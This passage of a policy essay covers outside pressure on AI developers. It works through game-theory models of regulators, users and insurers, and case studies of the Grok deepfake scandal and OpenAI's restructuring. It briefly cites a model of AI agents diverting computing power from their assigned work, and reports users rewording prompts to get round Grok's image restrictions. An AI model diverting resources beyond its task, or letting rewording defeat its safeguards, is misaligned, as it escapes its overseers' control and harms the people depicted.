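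Voluntary action can also weaken the demand for regulation. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less supportive of stricter rules, but only when nearly every company in the industry joined. If the same is true of AI, Anthropic's pause in training would do little to reduce demand for a law, while a similar promise by every leading developer might reduce it a lot.

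Activists may still be useful where there is a regulator, because the regulator may favour the industry. Daubanes and Rochet, in *Activists versus Captured Regulators*, model activists who know less than the regulator and whose campaigns waste resources. Society can be better off with them anyway, because they discipline a captured regulator.

### Users who judge the regulator

Egorov and Harstad assume that the regulator wants the firm to change. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, ask why a regulator would enforce the rules at all. In their model, which uses evolutionary game theory, people copy others who are doing better instead of working out the best strategy. Users adopt or refuse an AI system, developers make it safe or unsafe, and regulators enforce or neglect the rules.

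In the basic version of the model, regulators receive funding whenever users adopt AI, for instance from taxes on sales, even if the regulators enforce nothing. Enforcement costs money, so regulators always end up with more by not enforcing, however large the fines for developers. Developers then ignore safety. Users adopt unsafe AI if it is still slightly useful, and refuse all AI if unsafe AI is harmful.

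Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers helps only partly. In some simulations it produces a cycle in which enforcement makes developers safe, regulators stop enforcing because they have nobody left to catch, and unsafe products return.

The result is better if users adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation, because a negligent regulator then loses its funding. In one set of simulations, funding is worth 4 and enforcement costs 0.5, so once developers are safe, enforcing still pays if more than an eighth of users adopt on this condition. Being safe costs a developer 0.5 and the fine for being unsafe is 1.5, so if every regulator enforces, safety pays when more than a third of users adopt. If enforcement costs 5, more than the funding, conditional trust fails unless the reward for catching offenders is high. It can even leave users worse off, because they go without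 AI that was imperfect but useful.

Users can also put collective pressure on the regulator by refusing the product. This works only if they can tell a good regulator from a bad one. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that regulators could announce their tests in advance and register models so that users know which evaluation belongs to which system. Their model leaves out competition, since users cannot choose between developers and companies cannot move to a country with weaker rules.

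Balabanova and colleagues included media in their model partly to explain how users might learn about regulators. Later work changes the players and the definition of trust. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) uses language models as users, developers and regulators. They trusted less and broke rules more often than the theory predicts, and making trust conditional sometimes undermined cooperation. Their choices are weak evidence of how people would behave. *Trust or Check?* models repeated interactions between users and developers and defines trust as checking less often. It warns that ordinary incentives can allow AI companies to shift growing risks onto their users.

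### How a weak rule can lower safety

Some outside actors are also targets of regulation. A hospital supplier that builds a diagnostic tool on a developer's model is the developer's customer, but a law may hold it responsible for the tool's safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a game between the maker of a general model and a company that adapts it. The maker sets the model's initial level of safety, which the adapter can then raise. The two share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the final product, and each pays a cost proportional to the square of the safety it adds.

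In an invented example, each gets half of a revenue of 4 per unit of safety, and the cost constant is 1.

| Rule | Safety the maker provides | Final safety | Maker's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Adapter must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Maker must reach 1.2 and adapter 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

Without a rule, the maker spends 1 on safety because a less safe final product would earn less. If the law requires the adapter to bring the product's safety to 1.8, the maker can spend nothing and leave all the safety work to the adapter. Final safety and the adapter's profit are then both lower than they would be without the rule. In this example, any requirement between 1.5 and 2 has that effect. A requirement of 3 would raise safety, but the maker would do only enough to keep the adapter in business.

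The rule on both companies makes each better off. Neither would choose the higher level of safety alone, but each gains when the law requires it of the other too. In the full model, the companies also bargain over how to split the revenue. Laufer and colleagues find that the backfiring is robust as long as, without the rule, the maker would have spent something on safety and the adapter would have made a profit. In one of their examples, a minimum safety level for three adapters lowered safety in two of the three products.

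A rule that makes only business customers responsible for safety could weaken the pressure they put on a developer. A developer that neglects safety would otherwise lose sales, but under the rule its customers must fix the problem themselves. They would then have good reason to lobby for rules on the developer as well.

### Helping outsiders to act

Investors may need the state's help because none of them bears the full risk their money creates. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models companies whose AI agents divert computing power from the work it was meant for, which raises the chance of a loss for everyone. Each investor allows for that chance but ignores its own effect on it. A small coordinated cut in AI capacity can therefore benefit people generally in the one-sector version of the model, but in a two-sector example the market invests too little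 in one sector.

Governments can also pay outsiders to act. *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?* (Sákovics and Steiner, 2012) analyses whom to subsidise when success depends on many people joining. The best targets are those whose participation helps others most and who gain least from others' participation. The paper's example is technology adoption, but the same reasoning applies to the payoff table. When outsiders differ, the threshold of 1 − c becomes 1 minus the average c, weighted by how much support each outsider provides.

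Suppose 50 large companies provide half of a developer's support and 5,000 small ones provide the other half. Each large company would gain $10 million if the developer gave way, each small one would gain $500,000, and c is 0.4 for all of them, so the threshold is 0.6. If a government divides $100 million equally among the large companies, each gets $2 million, their c falls to 0.2 and the threshold rises to 0.7. If it divides the $100 million among the small companies instead, the threshold rises only to 0.62.

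The law can make it cheaper for customers to leave an AI developer, though no government is known to pay them to do so. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers switch and bans switching charges from January 2027. The Act could cover AI models sold as a cloud service, and it limits the exit fees a developer might otherwise use to keep its customers.

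Protecting whistleblowers makes it less risky for insiders to provide evidence, and it also makes their silence more informative. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer is hiding a serious breach. Insiders would report a real breach 10% of the time without legal protection and 60% of the time with it, and they never raise false alarms. If nobody speaks up, the chance of a hidden breach is 18% without protection and 9% with it.

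Insurance requirements work without much coordination. An insurer that estimates a 0.1% yearly chance of a $10 billion loss must charge at least $10 million a year, and one that estimates a 2% chance must charge at least $200 million. A dangerous developer therefore pays more even if it loses no customers. American nuclear law requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and also to contribute if damage from an accident at any reactor exceeds that coverage, so each has a financial interest in the others' safety. AI insurers would need far better access to developers than they have now, and the worst losses could exceed what any insurer can pay.

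Several of these measures were law by December 2026. California's frontier AI law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from retaliating against employees who handle safety risks and report a catastrophic danger. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires incident reports within 72 hours and takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI have applied since August 2025, and its regulators have been able to fine developers since August 2026. None of these laws requires insurance.

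The state does not always share what it learns with other outsiders. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so a customer may never hear of a breach that officials know about. Anyone can read the frameworks that developers publish, but developers write these themselves.

Comparable US federal measures were still proposals, including the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from December 2026, describes three larger proposals that would each let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. This liability would give developers a reason to buy insurance even if the law didn't require it.

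### The Grok image scandal

Around the New Year of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began using it to create sexualised images of real women and some children. The images spread on X, the social network that xAI owned. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. Britain's regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, followed by California's attorney general on 14 January and the European Commission on 26 January.

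App stores had the most direct power among private actors. On 9 January, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok until X had dealt with the violations, according to Reuters' *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off* (2026). The senators had no authority to order this, so they warned that doing nothing would undermine the companies' claims "in public and in court" that their stores are safer than direct downloads, according to the letter quoted in the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*. They also contrasted the companies' inaction with how quickly they had removed other apps. Apple had taken down ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, in October 2025 after the Justice Department asked it to, so a government can also use app stores against its critics.

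Neither store removed Grok, but Apple privately pressed xAI for changes. According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store over deepfake*, Apple told the senators in a letter on 30 January that it had found X and Grok in breach of its rules and had demanded a plan to moderate content. Apple rejected xAI's first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". It then accepted a revised version of X but told xAI that it could remove Grok unless the app changed further, and it approved Grok only after another submission.

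Apple could act alone because losing access to the iPhone would hurt xAI badly whatever other companies did. Keeping the threat private avoided a public fight with a company that was already suing Apple over its treatment of Grok in the App Store. But advertisers, customers and Google could not respond to a private threat, as they might have to a public one.

Customers and investors did not visibly follow the regulators. On 6 January, after the scandal had begun, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. This is weak evidence that investors were indifferent, because they had probably agreed to most of the funding before the images spread, but SpaceX still bought the company in February. On 12 January, while other governments were investigating, Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon, one of the largest possible customers, would bring Grok onto its networks.

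The changes xAI made look more like a response to regulators than to customers. By 9 January it had reduced image generation in replies for non-paying users, but MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026) reports that the tools still worked for subscribers and in the Grok app. Later it limited the editing of images of real people and blocked some image generation in certain countries, though NBC News found that users could still get round some of the restrictions by rewording their requests. A company trying to satisfy offended customers would have little reason to vary its standards by country, while one trying to comply with each country's law would. This fits the prediction that a firm facing an active regulator self-regulates to avoid public regulation. But Apple made its demands in the same weeks, so it is impossible to say how much Apple and the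 regulators each contributed.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and that nonprofit controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, which the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could challenge the plan because the nonprofit's assets had to serve its charitable mission.

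Outside actors disagreed about whether OpenAI should restructure. Investors were pushing for it, and SoftBank, which led the March 2025 funding round, could cut its investment by $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Coalitions of California charities opposed the plan and asked the state's attorney general to protect the nonprofit's assets. In April, former employees and prominent AI researchers signed an open letter against it. None of these opponents supplied much that OpenAI needed, so they could not have hurt it by withdrawing support.

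The outside actors aimed at the officials instead, as the model predicts when a regulator is present. OpenAI agreed in May to leave the nonprofit in control before either official had gone to court, so the company changed course before public regulation arrived.

The model also leaves out what regulators can learn from opponents' arguments. It assumes that the regulator already knows everything relevant, but the attorneys general were dealing with an unusual company and received detailed legal analysis from former employees and charity experts. How much this analysis influenced them is unknown, since they might have reached the same view without it.

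The deal the attorneys general allowed in October gave both sides part of what they wanted. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company and the power to appoint and remove its directors. Microsoft received about 27%. The attorneys general required directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security questions, and kept a safety committee at the nonprofit that can stop a model's release. Investors got the conventional shares they had asked for, and SoftBank completed its investment in December.

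Some of the groups that had campaigned against the plan thought the conditions too weak, partly because the same people hold most of the seats on both boards. These groups had no further way to force OpenAI to change, because the attorneys general had agreed not to oppose the deal. In Egorov and Harstad's model, the activist would have been satisfied at this point, since any regulation ends the dispute and delivers the full benefit.
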